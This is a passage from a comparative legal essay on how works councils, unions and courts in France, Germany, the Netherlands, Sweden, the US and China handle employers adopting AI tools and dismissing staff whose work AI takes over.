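| Nanterre, February 2025 | Whole departments, in a "pilot" | Staff already using it | Yes |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Staff at two publishers | Writing and editing | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025: Raiponse | 1,500 employees | Nothing new, according to the judge | No |
| Paris, September 2025: MedIAGen | 800 people, then everyone | Possible changes to how staff work | Yes |
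| Nanterre, January 2026 | Everyone, instead of two units | Appraisals and project assignments | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Volunteers, for four months | Hypothetical | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | Editorial staff | Nature and volume of tasks | Yes |

How advanced the technology is does little to explain when employers must consult workers. Raiponse moved to a large language model without a consultation, while CS Group had to consult about software that did roughly what the old software had done. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that the effects on employees matter more than the tool's technical features, and adds that a works council can apparently now invoke its right to be consulted on new technology even when the technology isn't new.

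The MedIAGen and Copilot 365 cases are the hardest pair to reconcile, because both tools are general assistants that nobody had to use. The best explanation is that MedIAGen was being extended to the whole workforce, while Copilot was in a trial with an end date. If the Copilot trial had continued much longer, the council would have had a much stronger claim, as in Nanterre in 2025.

Under Article L. 2312-8, the Copilot council argued only that there was a major change to working conditions. The France Télévisions council also argued that the company was introducing a new technology, a ground that is easier to prove. CMS think the Copilot council would have lost on either ground, because a new technology must have foreseeable effects on work too. The Court of Appeal's judgment makes this less certain, although that court also pointed to significant effects.

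All these tests concern the effect on employees, so harm to the people a system decides about matters only if the system also changes somebody's job. Under French rules, a benefits office that let a program like MiDAS make its fraud findings would have to consult its staff, because their work would change completely. But a company that replaced its scoring program with a less accurate one, without changing its staff's routine, could argue that it had nothing to consult them about, even if the change harmed its customers.

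### Consultation on suspicion

Employers' lawyers object that judges have made the duty to consult too easy to trigger. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor at CMS, argues this in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, written after the France Télévisions ruling. The judge admitted that MedIAGen's effect on employees was not precisely known but ordered a consultation because of its potential effects. Loiseau calls this a mere suspicion of risk. A council doesn't have to prove that harm has occurred, but in his view it should provide some objective evidence of a foreseeable risk. It can't rely on an expert to supply that evidence later, since the right to an expert depends on there being something to examine. In this case, some 800 people had been using the platform for months, long enough to notice any effects.

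The main reply is that the consultation is supposed to find out what the effects are. Before a rollout, the employer has the contract, the test results and the usage figures, while the council often has only a slide presentation. If the council must first show how the tool will affect work, it needs the very information it is seeking through the consultation. The months of use at France Télévisions support Loiseau's argument less than they seem to, because the company was better placed than the council to study them.

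Loiseau's argument is stronger on the burden of consultation. Most office software now comes with AI features, and an employer that had to wait a month before every update would spend much of the year consulting. Council members would also spend their limited hours on spelling checkers instead of appraisal systems. Suspending a tool can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. France Télévisions said it had built MedIAGen because employees were connecting to outside AI services from their work computers and putting company data at risk. If the platform is suspended, employees may go back to those services.

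Loiseau suggests judges should weigh the drawbacks of a suspension against its usefulness, and suspend a tool only if the employer could still change its plans in response to the opinion. This condition is reasonable, and AI tools will usually meet it because a company can switch off software much more easily than it can undo a move to new premises. The judge in the MedIAGen case considered this and found that the final decision could still benefit from the council's opinion.

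Loiseau also points to the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers companies such as Uber. It requires consultation when a platform introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes their use. A similar threshold for all employers would spare them from consulting on small updates. But "substantial" would have to include changes in the system's error rate, or a case like Raiponse would still not require consultation.

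An employer and its unions can also agree on a procedure in advance. In *Comment j'ai négocié un accord de méthode sur l'IA dans mon entreprise*, Domergue interviews David Nicolay, a union delegate who negotiated such an agreement at the packaging manufacturer Albéa Tubes. The agreement sets up a framework for consultation, a register of the AI tools in use and an alert system. The register lets the council see what is coming and save its expert for the tools that matter. This is probably better for both sides than a court case over every AI assistant, but it depends on an employer willing to negotiate. Infopro's councils first asked for talks on how to handle AI, and went to court because management kept refusing.

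### The weaker duties in EU law

The EU's framework directive on informing and consulting employees, Directive 2002/14/EC, applies in every member state. Each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must consult on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation, early enough for employee representatives to study the plans, and must give a reasoned response. The directive doesn't mention new technology separately, so where national law goes no further than the directive, a works council has to show that the AI tool will substantially change the organisation of work, which is a higher threshold than the one in the French Article.

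Countries choose their own penalties, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris cited the directive when it suspended MedIAGen. Councils elsewhere could make the same argument, but the directive does not require courts to stop a project, and a fine might be enough.

Before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, an employer must inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (AI Act, Article 26(7)). High-risk uses at work include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and evaluation. The duty was due to start in August 2026, the date given in a guide by the French union federation Solidaires, but it has been postponed to December 2027 along with the other rules for stand-alone high-risk systems.

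| | French Article L. 2312-8 | Directive 2002/14 | AI Act, Article 26(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New technology likely to affect workers | Substantial change in work organisation | High-risk AI system at work |
| Employer's duty | Inform, wait for an opinion, give reasons | Inform, consult, give reasons | Inform |
| Right to an expert | Yes, under a separate Article | Left to each country | No |
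| Can a court suspend the tool? | Yes | Left to each country | Left to each country |

Article 26(7) requires less than consultation, because the employer needn't wait for a reply, compare the system with its staff or hand over test results. It also covers fewer tools, since it applies only to high-risk systems. Infopro's writing assistants probably wouldn't qualify, although CS Group's software might if managers use it to evaluate people. The exemption for AI already on the market can also exclude older systems. Solidaires stress that the AI Act's duties come on top of consultation, so French works councils keep their existing rights. Article 26(7) will matter most in workplaces where staff representatives now learn about an AI system only after it has started to assess staff.

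### What a suspension buys

A consultation should delay a project by one or two months. The employers in these cases refused to consult and were delayed much longer. CS Group's council asked for a consultation and an expert on 17 September 2025. A two-month consultation would have ended in mid-November, about ten days after the Whoz licence expired. Instead, the company halted its rollout to wait for the judge, who ruled at the end of January, and the consultation had yet to take place.

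The daily penalties give an employer a reason to comply, but they are capped, so it can calculate the most it would have to pay. CS Group faced a penalty of €500 a day for failing to open the consultation and another €500 a day for failing to suspend the software, each for at most 90 days. Ignoring both would have cost €90,000. A company with over 2,000 employees might be able to afford that, although the council could have gone back to court, and obstructing a works council is a criminal offence in France.

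SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the staff representatives' account, says that Infopro's management switched off only two tools, at the end of August 2025, and opened the consultation in late September. The councils' expert firm spent two months on the project and concluded that employees lacked information and training, and that management had no idea how AI would affect their jobs. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions and asked for a charter on the use of AI and further consultations as the project developed. Management refused, promised a training plan and switched the tools back on by early December, a little over three months after suspending them. The representatives thought the training plan, the only concession, was too small, though management may disagree.

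In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would abolish all 19 of its copy editors' posts, across 26 publications, and give the work to AI. *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026) reports that management opened the redundancy plan before it had demonstrated the tool. A union delegate who saw the demonstration said that the tool's rewrite made the article longer, and that its fact-checking consisted of highlighting the facts. Tests were still going on. If that account is accurate, Infopro clearly delegated the work too early, although the decisions involved were minor ones about punctuation and headlines.

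Gisi's council went to court again in July. It argued that the company had not simulated the new workflow, had ignored the differences between magazines, and had admitted that people would need to check the AI's work but had not counted the hours this would take (Paquette, 2026, *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*). The council's expert predicted overload and poorer work.

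On 15 September 2026 the Créteil court suspended Gisi's reorganisation and the dismissal of its eight copy editors. Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026) confirms the date and the number of posts. The judge required the company to test the AI tool in real conditions and produce trial issues, to establish which of the copy editors' tasks the tool could take over. The penalty is €8,000 a day for three months, or about €720,000 in total.

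This order comes closest of the French orders to the third of the five conditions, because the employer has to produce evidence of what the AI can do before dismissing the people who do that work now. But the judge ordered the tests because of the risk to employees' health, mainly from overwork. A tool that let mistakes reach readers would still pass a workload test if no employee had to correct them.

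A council that acts early can still fail because of timing. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), which did not involve AI, the online media company Konbini planned to dismiss nine people, including a quarter of its journalists. Its council appointed an expert to study the effect on the remaining staff. The court upheld the annulment of the appointment because the company had not yet planned a new organisation and the project was only a sketch. It also held that the dispute over the expert had not paused the one-month consultation on the dismissals, which had therefore expired. An employer that wants AI to replace fewer than ten people could try to announce the dismissals first and explain the software later. The council could still demand a consultation on the software, but by then the deadline for its opinion on the dismissals might have passed.

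## When the works council must agree

A German works council can sometimes withhold its consent to an AI tool, whereas a French one can only delay it. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils codetermination over a fixed list of matters, and an AI rollout often involves at least one of them. On those matters, the employer must wait until the council agrees or an arbitration body called the conciliation board rules in its place.

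The right exists only where employees have elected a works council. They may elect one in any establishment with at least five employees but are not required to, and fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have one.

### A rollout in Germany

Suppose an insurer with 600 employees at one site, 80 of whom assess claims, buys an AI system that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. An assessor confirms or overrules the recommendation, and the system records who did so and how long it took. Under the Act, in the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, the rollout goes like this:

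1. **Information.** Section 90 requires the insurer to tell the council in due time about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to hand over the documents. The two sides then discuss the effects on employees, early enough for objections to change the plans. This much is ordinary consultation.
2. **An expert.** Under section 80(3), a council may bring in an expert if it needs one. Since 2021 the Act has deemed the expert necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The insurer pays, although the two sides must first agree on the details.
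3. **Consent to monitoring.** Section 87(1) no. 6 requires the council's consent before the insurer brings in or uses technology "designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. German courts have long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions don't matter. The log of each assessor's speed is enough.
4. **Consent to selection guidelines.** Section 95 requires consent to the criteria for recruiting, transferring, regrading or dismissing people, including when AI helps to draw them up. The insurer would need it for a program that ranks assessors for redundancy.
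5. **The conciliation board.** If the talks fail, either side can take the monitoring question to a board with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair. The labour court appoints the chair if they can't agree on one. The chair votes only after a tie, which in practice often makes the chair's vote the one that counts.
6. **The works agreement.** The result is a written contract that binds the insurer and applies directly to every employee it covers. Employees can't sign away their rights under it unless the council agrees.

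If an employer skips the council, the council can ask a labour court to block the rollout or suspend a system already in use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers. A court may also find that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system. The council's right over monitoring also covers systems that the employer installed before the workforce elected a council. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts many older systems from its high-risk rules.

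The council can't block the system for ever, although people often call this right a veto. The board could let the insurer use the system on condition that it deletes the assessors' individual figures after thirty days. The board has to weigh the interests of the business and of the employees concerned. The Act doesn't mention the insurer's customers, so a board could approve a system that wrongly refuses one claim in five but treats the assessors fairly.

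### The trigger is monitoring

The council's strongest right depends on whether a system can monitor employees, and replacing their judgment doesn't trigger it. If the insurer drops the recommendations and lets the software decide every claim, no assessors are left to confirm anything, so the system records nothing about them. Section 87(1) no. 6 may then require the council's agreement only for the logs of the few technicians who run the software, leaving the council with less power over software that replaces the 80 assessors than over software that helps them.

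This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to protect employees from surveillance. Most workplace software records who used it and when, so in practice the right covers many tools. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* notes that it regularly applies to stand-alone AI systems and to AI features in ordinary programs, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The right is therefore broad but poorly targeted, since it covers a meeting summariser because of its log files and may miss a fully automatic claims system.

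A council can, however, trade its consent for other concessions. If the insurer needs a quick agreement on the log files, the council can ask in return for something the Act doesn't guarantee, such as a promise to test the system on old claims first. How much it gets depends on how urgently the insurer needs the agreement. A council that cares mainly about jobs may prefer a ban on dismissals, which does nothing for customers.

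Software that replaces managers may also leave workers unable to elect a local works council. In three decisions of 28 January 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered workers who get their instructions mostly through an app (press release quoted in Benecke 2026). Workers in a particular area can elect their own council only if that area is an establishment or an independent part of one, which requires some organisation of its own. When an app assigns the jobs, the area may have no local management to make it independent. The workers may still have a vote in a larger unit, but its council could be in another city.

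Public employees have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal law has no special AI rules like those in the Works Constitution Act, and asks whether this really leaves public employees with less say. Staff councils do have codetermination rights over monitoring technology. But if a German benefits office installed a system like MiDAS, its staff council would have the same difficulty as the insurer's council, because the system would monitor claimants rather than staff.

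### ChatGPT in Hamburg

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court gave what seems to have been the first German ruling on codetermination and generative AI. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, had allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work and had put guidelines on the intranet. Use was voluntary. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), employees who used the tools opened private accounts, paid for them themselves and worked through a web browser. The company couldn't see who had an account or what they typed into it.

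In December 2023 the works council demanded that the company block the tools until the two sides had a works agreement on AI, and take the guidelines down. It then asked the court for an urgent order and lost on all three of its arguments:

- **Conduct.** Section 87(1) no. 1 covers rules on how employees behave in the establishment, such as a dress code. The court held that the guidelines were about how to do the work, which the employer may regulate alone.
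- **Monitoring.** Any pressure from being watched came from the companies that run the tools, and the employer had no access to their data. The browser did record usage, but a works agreement already covered that.
- **Health.** Section 87(1) no. 7 covers the prevention of accidents and illness. The council had argued that AI put employees under mental stress but had not described any specific danger.

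The result would have been different on slightly different facts. Fingerle and Schubert think the council would have had a right to codetermination if the company had supplied accounts whose data it could access and evaluate, as with Microsoft Office 365. The council might also have won its argument about health with a proper assessment of the strain on particular jobs. A rule requiring employees to report colleagues who misused AI would probably have counted as a rule on conduct. Loschelder (2024) attributes the outcome to the use being voluntary and through private accounts.

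The court applied the wording of the Act correctly, but the result is awkward. A company can avoid codetermination by sending its staff to private accounts, but has to negotiate if it buys a secure version that lets it check whether anyone pastes in patient records. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal later required consultation in a case that included general tools such as ChatGPT, because the French rule depends on the effect on people's work. A French council in the Hamburg council's position would have had a better chance of being consulted, though it couldn't have insisted on an agreement.

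### What goes into a works agreement

The metalworkers' union IG Metall has made binding agreements on how its own 2,500 employees use AI. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, employees first tried the tools together in a protected setting, and the agreements grew out of what they learned. The rules are meant to let people use AI more, but to rule it out in some cases. Trying a tool first shows people what it gets wrong before they write the rules for it.

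Employers have templates too, such as *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026) from vbw, the Bavarian employers' federation. It covers all employees except senior executives and sets out a procedure for introducing AI systems. Its definition of AI comes from the AI Act and may leave out programs with fixed rules, whereas the Works Constitution Act covers any technical device that can monitor employees.

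An agreement at the insurer might include these terms:

| Term | Could the conciliation board impose it? |
|---|---|
| The insurer may not use the logs in appraisals | Yes, because it concerns monitoring |
| The insurer deletes individual figures after 30 days | Yes, because it concerns monitoring |
| The insurer tests the system on 1,000 old claims before launch | Probably not |
| The insurer repeats the test after each major update | Probably not |

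The last two terms would do the most to prevent premature delegation, because they produce evidence about the system's errors. But they concern how the insurer runs its business, so the council would probably have to negotiate for them. It would be well placed to ask, because it would have an expert who can describe a good test and members who know which claims are hard.

Either side can end a works agreement with three months' notice unless the agreement says otherwise. On matters that the board can decide, however, the old terms still apply until the two sides reach a new agreement. The insurer could therefore drop the tests after three months' notice but would remain bound by the rules on the logs.

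### When the jobs go

If the insurer decides to dismiss its assessors, sections 111 and 112 apply. In companies with more than twenty employees entitled to vote, they cover changes likely to substantially disadvantage a large part of the workforce. The Act lists large-scale staff cuts and "entirely new work methods" among these changes. The employer has to inform the council of the planned change, consult it and negotiate with it over two documents.

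The first is a reconciliation of interests, which settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The council might ask the insurer to keep twenty assessors for disputed claims or to wait a year. The conciliation board can mediate but can't impose an agreement, so the insurer can refuse every request and go ahead once it has seriously tried to agree.

The second is the social plan, which compensates employees for what they lose. Here the board can decide, and it must consider the employees' chances of finding other work and what the company can afford. The amount doesn't depend on how well the software assesses claims. German employers often start from half a month's pay for each year of service. If the 80 assessors earn €4,500 a month and have worked there for twelve years on average, each would get €27,000, or €2.16 million in all. Their wages cost €4.32 million a year, so the insurer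 would recover the money in six months, not counting the price of the software.

In an establishment of more than 500 employees, a pure staff cut leads to an enforceable social plan only if it affects at least 10 percent of them and no fewer than 60 people. An insurer that dismissed 55 assessors might therefore try to pay nothing. The council would answer that letting AI decide claims is an entirely new work method, in which case the threshold for pure staff cuts wouldn't apply.

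An insurer that goes ahead without trying to reach a reconciliation of interests owes compensation to the employees it dismisses. Covington describes injunctions in this situation as controversial, and German courts disagree about whether a works council can get one. Assessors can still challenge their own dismissals under separate rules that require the employer to have a valid ground.

One right does give the council something like a written justification. Under section 92a it can propose ways to save jobs, including new working methods and retraining, and the employer must discuss them. In an establishment with more than 100 employees, an employer that rejects the proposals must give its reasons in writing. The council could propose that the software handle simple claims and people handle the rest, and the insurer would have to explain in writing if it refused. But the explanation could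 be a single paragraph, and no board examines whether the reasons are good.

A paper before the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes how management was free to ignore works councils' detailed plans for a cheaper production line and better use of their plant. It calls for much wider compulsory codetermination, because councils often have only a right to information or consultation on the questions that matter most to the workforce.

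As in France, the objection to a veto is that the insurer might have to keep 80 people doing work that software does better, and here its customers would pay for that in their premiums. This is a good argument against giving the council the final decision, but a weaker one against making the insurer show a neutral board how often its software is wrong, because the insurer would still decide.

### The price of agreement

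Employers complain mainly about delay. *German Government Reform Package* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes consent to monitoring technology as a frequent source of administrative work and delay in digital projects. CMS adds that works councils often react defensively to a feature simply because it is labelled "artificial intelligence", even when it only drafts meeting minutes. Employees who want the feature have to wait while the two sides negotiate.

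In July 2026 Germany's governing coalition announced, in the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), that employers should be able to introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, in line with the works council's codetermination rights. It asked employers and unions to propose by mid-October how the law might change. In September the employers went further and called for limits on works councils' participation during crises and restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). IG Metall rejected the idea within days.

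*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the union confederation DGB and the employers' confederation BDA agreed in December on a joint position on the opportunities of AI, but have so far not agreed on codetermination.

Exempting small updates would meet part of the employers' complaint, but it raises the same difficulty as the chatbot at France Télévisions, because an update that looks small can change what a system gets wrong. A framework agreement like the one at Albéa Tubes would also save time, without a new law. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026), Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute close to the unions, credits works councils with reducing the risks for their colleagues but considers standards above the company level indispensable.

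### The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States

Dutch law is similar to German law on monitoring but stricter on the decision to automate. Companies with at least 50 employees must have a works council. Under Article 27 of the Works Councils Act, the employer needs the council's consent for policies on hiring, dismissal, promotion and appraisal, on employees' personal data, and on systems suitable for monitoring them. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission, which the judge grants if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty business reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

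Article 25 of the same Act covers important new technology and large staff cuts. The council can only advise on these, but an employer that departs from its advice must normally wait a month. During that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges ask whether the employer, having weighed the interests involved, could reasonably have come to its decision, and they can order it to withdraw the decision. A Dutch insurer would therefore have to defend in court its reasons for replacing the assessors, which a German one wouldn't. The judges leave employers plenty of room, and an employer with a well-documented plan will usually win, but many of the rollouts described so far were not well documented.

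In Sweden, the Co-determination in the Workplace Act of 1976 requires an employer with a collective agreement to negotiate with the union, on its own initiative, before deciding on any important change to its operations. Lawyers call this primary negotiation. The trigger suits AI much better than the German one, since replacing 80 assessors is plainly an important change whether or not anything monitors them. If local talks fail, the union can take the matter to national level, and the employer normally has to wait for those talks to end before making the final decision. An employer that skips the negotiation owes damages, but its decision usually stands.

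American law distinguishes between working conditions and the business itself. An employer must bargain in good faith with its employees' union over wages, hours and other terms of employment. It needn't reach agreement on these, and after a genuine deadlock it may carry out its last offer.

*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) limits which business decisions an employer must bargain over. The company cleaned nursing homes. After a dispute with one home over the cleaning fee, it ended the contract and dismissed the 35 or so people who worked there, without bargaining with their new union. The Supreme Court held that an employer has to bargain over a decision of this kind only if the benefit for labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, and that closing part of a business for economic reasons doesn't pass that test. The company did have to bargain over the effects,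 such as severance pay.

People sometimes cite the case as if it had settled the law on automation, but in a footnote the Court expressly left automation open, to be judged on its particular facts. Two lines of argument are available:

- For the union, the best precedent is *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), in which the Supreme Court made a manufacturer bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's. The company had gone on doing the same business with cheaper labour. An insurer that replaces its assessors with AI also sells the same policies as before, and a union could offer to lower the costs.
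- For the employer, the best text is Justice Stewart's separate opinion in the same case. Stewart put investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", over which there is no duty to bargain.

The union seems to have the better argument where the insurer's motive is to cut labour costs, because bargaining can address those costs. Its argument is weaker where the insurer wants AI because AI judges claims more accurately. Many contracts also reserve such decisions to management.

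| | Who represents staff | What triggers the duty | If the two sides disagree about replacing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Works council | Monitoring, conduct or selection guidelines for consent; large job losses for negotiation | The employer decides and pays under a social plan |
| Netherlands | Works council | Monitoring and staff policies for consent; important technology for advice | A court can overturn an unreasonable decision |
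| Sweden | Trade union | Any important change to operations | The employer decides after negotiating |
| United States | Trade union | Working conditions, but not core business decisions | The employer decides, after bargaining at least over the effects |

Fewer than one in ten private-sector employees in the United States have a union to bargain for them, so for most of them the question doesn't arise. A strong union can win more than the law requires. Dockworkers on the American east and gulf coasts closed the ports for three days in October 2024, in a strike partly over automation. The six-year contract they ratified the following February keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, which their employers had no legal duty to accept.

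## Justifying a dismissal when AI takes over the job

Dockworkers can strike for a ban on automation, but most people who lose their jobs to software deal with their employer individually. In many countries, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, and the employee can ask a court to review it. Judges have recently disagreed on whether AI taking over an employee's work is a valid reason.

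### The rule and its gap

The international version of the rule is in the *Termination of Employment Convention* (1982), or Convention 158, of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Under Article 4, an employer may dismiss a worker only for a reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, or with the "operational requirements" of the business. Replacing a competent worker with AI can only fall under operational requirements. The worker can appeal to an impartial body such as a court, and doesn't have to bear the burden of proof alone.

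Under Article 9(3) of the Convention, a court must be able to check whether the operational reason given for a dismissal was the real one, but each country decides how far its courts may also judge whether the reason was good enough. If an insurer dismisses a claims assessor and cites AI, for example, a court can find out whether AI is really why the assessor lost the job, but national law determines whether it can also rule that AI wasn't a good enough reason.

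The International Labour Organization's 1982 Termination of Employment Convention covers dismissals for technological reasons. Under Articles 13 and 14, an employer considering such dismissals must tell workers' representatives the reasons and the number and kinds of workers likely to be affected. It must also consult them on ways to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects, such as finding the workers other jobs, and notify a public authority in writing. Countries may limit these duties to dismissals above a certain number, and many do.

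According to UNHCR's *ILO Convention C158*, last updated in November 2024, 35 countries are parties, including France, Spain and Sweden. China, Germany, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are not. Brazil ratified the Convention in 1995 and withdrew a year later. Its Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazilian Supreme Court Concludes Ruling Involving Convention 158* (2023). Several countries outside the Convention, including China, have a similar rule in their own law. Chinese courts have been especially strict with employers that cite AI.

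### Zhou's job

In November 2022, a technology company in Hangzhou hired a quality assurance supervisor whom the court identifies only as Zhou. He earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked the output of large language models, which included filtering out illegal content and privacy violations. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

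The company came to believe that AI could do the checking. In early 2025 it offered Zhou a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40 percent pay cut. When he refused, the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan.

Zhou took the dispute to arbitration, which normally comes before a lawsuit in Chinese employment cases. The panel found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him over 260,000 yuan. The company sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost, then appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again. That court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day.

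Accounts differ on when Zhou learned his employer's reason. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that the company cited AI's effect on his role when it dismissed him. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, he found out only during the arbitration. If Sixth Tone is right, he had to accept or refuse the transfer without knowing that his employer thought AI could do his work.

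The case turned on Article 40(3) of the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). It lets an employer end a contract when three things are true:

1. The objective circumstances on which the contract was based have changed greatly.
2. As a result, the original contract can't be performed.
3. The employer has consulted the employee about amending the contract, and they couldn't agree.

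The company failed on all three. The court held that a major change typically means something like a relocation or a merger, and that the company hadn't shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform. According to Sixth Tone, the judge reasoned that the company dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, not because it was closing a line of business or trying to stem losses. The court also held that the company's offer wasn't reasonable because the pay cut was so large.

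### The map collector in Beijing

An earlier case in Beijing had the same outcome. A man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to AI-led automated collection and closed his department. At the end of that year it dismissed him, citing a major change in objective circumstances. Liu won his arbitration, and L&E Global's *China* (2026) confirms that two courts agreed with the panel.

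Beijing's guidance for judges and arbitrators defines a major change as one that neither side could foresee when they signed the contract, and that makes the contract impossible to perform or so costly that holding someone to it would be plainly unfair. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) lists natural disasters as typical examples, along with moves, closures or changes of production that follow from a change in law or policy. Liu's employer had chosen AI to stay competitive. The panel called this a normal risk of technological change and held that the company couldn't pass it on to Liu. The company also couldn't prove that it had discussed amending his contract with him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), so it might well have lost anyway.

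The reasoning has weak points. Hardly anyone drafting a map collector's contract in 2009 could have foreseen the AI of 2024. The panel answers that an employer should expect new technology in general, which is fair but makes the test very hard to pass. The Hangzhou court's examples raise another difficulty, because companies choose to merge and often choose to relocate. If a merger can be an "objective" change, adopting AI can't be ruled out just because the company chose it.

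The better argument for these rulings is that companies that gain from replacing workers with AI should share the gains with those workers. Lu Jingbo, a lawyer who advises China's trade union federation, told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that the balance breaks if companies keep all the gains from new technology and workers bear the costs. An employer that saves a worker's salary of 25,000 yuan a month can afford to share some of it with that worker. The objection is that the rule treats a thriving company more harshly than a failing one, since cutting losses might justify a dismissal while finding a better method doesn't. It also gives employers a reason to describe an AI dismissal as something else.

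### What the Chinese courts left open

Chinese companies can still adopt AI and reduce their staff afterwards. A company and an employee may agree to end the contract and settle on any compensation they choose. A company may also offer a transfer, and its position is stronger if the employee refuses a reasonable offer. But the Hangzhou ruling shows only that a 40 percent pay cut is too much. It is still unclear whether 15 percent would be acceptable, or whether a supervisor has to accept a post without staff to supervise.

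According to CGTN, the court's guidance encourages companies to train people for more skilled work before considering a sideways transfer, and to compensate them for added costs such as a longer commute. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that a Guangzhou court ruled for a graphic designer surnamed Wei whose work AI had taken over, and that the judge said employers should offer another post or training before ending a contract. The rulings leave unclear how much training a company must pay for and what happens if the employee fails the course.

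Local practice also varies. CBL Translations, a legal translation firm, describes Beijing as strict, Shanghai as more lenient and Guangdong, where Wei worked, as in between. The authorities publish "typical cases" like Zhou's and Liu's as guidance, but other courts may decide differently.

The largest opening for employers is in the statute itself, where Article 41 allows collective redundancies when a company introduces "a major technological updating" and still has too many staff after amending their contracts. It applies when a company needs to cut more than 20 people, or a smaller number that makes up more than 10 percent of the workforce. The company must explain the situation to the union or all employees 30 days in advance, hear their opinions, submit its plan to the labour authority and pay ordinary severance. A company with 1,000 employees may therefore be able to dismiss 50 of them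 because of AI, even though it can't dismiss a single employee like Zhou for that reason. This makes some sense because a collective redundancy involves the union and the authorities, but a large employer could delay its AI dismissals until it has enough to qualify.

Companies have seldom used this ground so far. In statistics on Chinese layoff disputes that CBL Translations collected, employers mostly claimed operational difficulties or a changed economy. Companies may start to use it more often. In Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, a 32-year-old data developer describes his company's plan to dismiss half his department because AI can now do the work.

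The sums are also modest. Wei had received 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court added 35,000. Zhou's award is a little over ten months of his old salary. Even if the company also pays him the 311,695 yuan, the total is about 23 months' pay, which the company would save in salary in under two years, leaving aside what the AI costs. Enforcement is uncertain too. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state has neither the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously nor much interest in doing so. In *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, Swezey (2026) describes authorities who want both stable employment and rapid AI adoption.

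### Courts that leave the choice to the employer

Germany's Dismissal Protection Act covers most employees who have worked for more than six months in a business with more than ten staff. An employer that dismisses someone for business reasons must show that the job is permanently no longer needed and that it has no other suitable vacancy. If several employees do comparable work, the employer must consider their age, length of service, dependants and any severe disability when choosing whom to dismiss. If there is a works council, the employer must also consult it before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

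German courts reject the business decision behind such a dismissal only if it is obviously unreasonable or arbitrary, and saving money with software is neither. Lawyers currently treat replacement by AI like replacement by a new machine or an outside contractor, according to *AI代替人类员工* (德闻, 2026), a Deutsche Welle report on the Hangzhou case. Zhou might therefore have lost in Germany if his employer had no other suitable post for him.

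German judges require more proof when the business decision is little more than a decision to dismiss someone. If an insurer simply declares that AI lets it manage with one fewer assessor, it must explain how much work the software takes over and how the remaining staff will do the rest in normal hours, so it needs at least a rough idea of what the software can do.

Italy's best-known case is Tribunale di Roma (2025), judgment no. 9135, decided on 18 September 2025 with reasons filed on 19 November. A cybersecurity company hired a graphic designer in March 2022 and dismissed her in May 2023. American investment had dried up, the landlord had obtained an eviction order over unpaid rent, and the company was cutting everyone it didn't need for its two main products. The designer's manager took over her work and used AI tools for part of it.

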